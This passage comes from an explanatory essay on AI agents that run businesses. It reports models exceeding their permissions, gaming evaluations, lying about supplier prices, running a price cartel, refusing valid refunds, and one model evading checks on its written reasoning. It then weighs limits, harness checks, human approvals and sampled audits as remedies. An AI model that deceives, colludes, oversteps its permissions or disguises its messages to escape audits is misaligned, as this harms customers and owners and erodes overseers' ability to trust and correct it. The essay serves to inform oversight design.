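Other tests of conduct have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok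 4.7. Gaps this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But Opus 5.5 still made up prices when it bargained with suppliers, despite doing well on Gray Swan's test.

An agent's conduct may also get worse when its business is failing. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues' *Claude Coke* (2026) gave agents companies to run and looked at what they did when the companies lost money, which happened often. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and the available options were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. The researchers provided those options, so the experiments can't show how often a real agent would look for them. The results do suggest testing agents when their businesses are losing money as well as when they are profitable. Andon Labs has also put agents under pressure by threatening less profitable ones with shutdown in its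 Arena instructions for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests.

### Too generous and too ruthless

The agents in real shops mostly had the opposite fault. Claudius was too soft on customers, and Luna was too soft on staff. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In the Arena a couple of months later, Claude Opus 4.6 steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and ran a cartel that raised the price of water to $3.

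The newer model was more capable, but the setting had also changed. Claudius dealt with friendly people who wanted favours, while Opus 4.6 exchanged emails with rival AI agents and had a score to maximise. A model trained to be helpful may yield to requests from whoever it is dealing with, and the strongest request in the Arena was the owner's demand to make money.

The two faults need different remedies. Anthropic could help Claudius with better tools, but more information wouldn't have stopped Opus 5.5 from lying about the price of soda, because it already had the true price. Correcting one fault may also produce the other. If an owner tells an overly generous agent to stop wasting money on refunds, it may stop paying the ones she owes.

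### What limits, approvals and audits cost

The easiest remedy is to state the limits along with the goal. TechRepublic suggests telling agents not to make false claims, coordinate prices, refuse valid refunds or retaliate against people who complain. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models. Such instructions forbid only what a law-abiding owner would not want the agent to do. But instructions alone are not enough, because Fable 5 had already written that price-fixing was ruled out before it gave the practice another name.

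The harness can enforce some limits. Before an email goes to a supplier, a program can compare any price the agent says it pays with the firm's invoices, and block the email if they don't match. This check would have caught Opus 5.5's $1.00 soda claim without restricting honest bargaining. Cartels are harder to prevent. Blocking all messages to competitors would rule out explicit agreements, but also lawful trade, such as buying a rival's surplus stock. It might not keep prices down either. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high in a simulated market without exchanging messages.

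Requiring a person's approval reduces the agent's autonomy more. TechRepublic recommends human review of price changes, claims to suppliers, contract terms and refused refunds above a set level of value or risk. If the owner had to approve every email, the agent would be only an adviser in all dealings with other people. But a threshold based on value would miss a refused refund on a bottle of water, and Opus refused a great many small claims. The owner could instead let the agent pay small refunds and require approval only before it refuses one. She would lose some money to dishonest customers, as Claudius did, but she would see each refusal before the customer did.

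Audits leave the agent free to act and check its work afterwards. Andon Labs already looks for deception, power-seeking and scamming customers in the agents that run its real machines. An owner doesn't have to read everything. If a cartel takes 20 messages to arrange and she reads a random 5% of all messages, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent counts only money, she could also announce a deduction from its score if she catches it. At that rate of detection, a $5,000 deduction would outweigh the $3,000 gain, because the expected deduction is $3,200.

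That calculation assumes she would recognise the message when she saw it. An agent deterred only by the risk of detection has a reason to make its messages look innocent. thezvi's review quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading checks on its written reasoning in some tests. Checking what the agent did, such as whether its prices rose on the same day as a rival's, is therefore safer than relying on its explanations. For a business the size of a vending machine, reading 5% of 6,000 messages at two minutes each would take the owner about ten hours a year.
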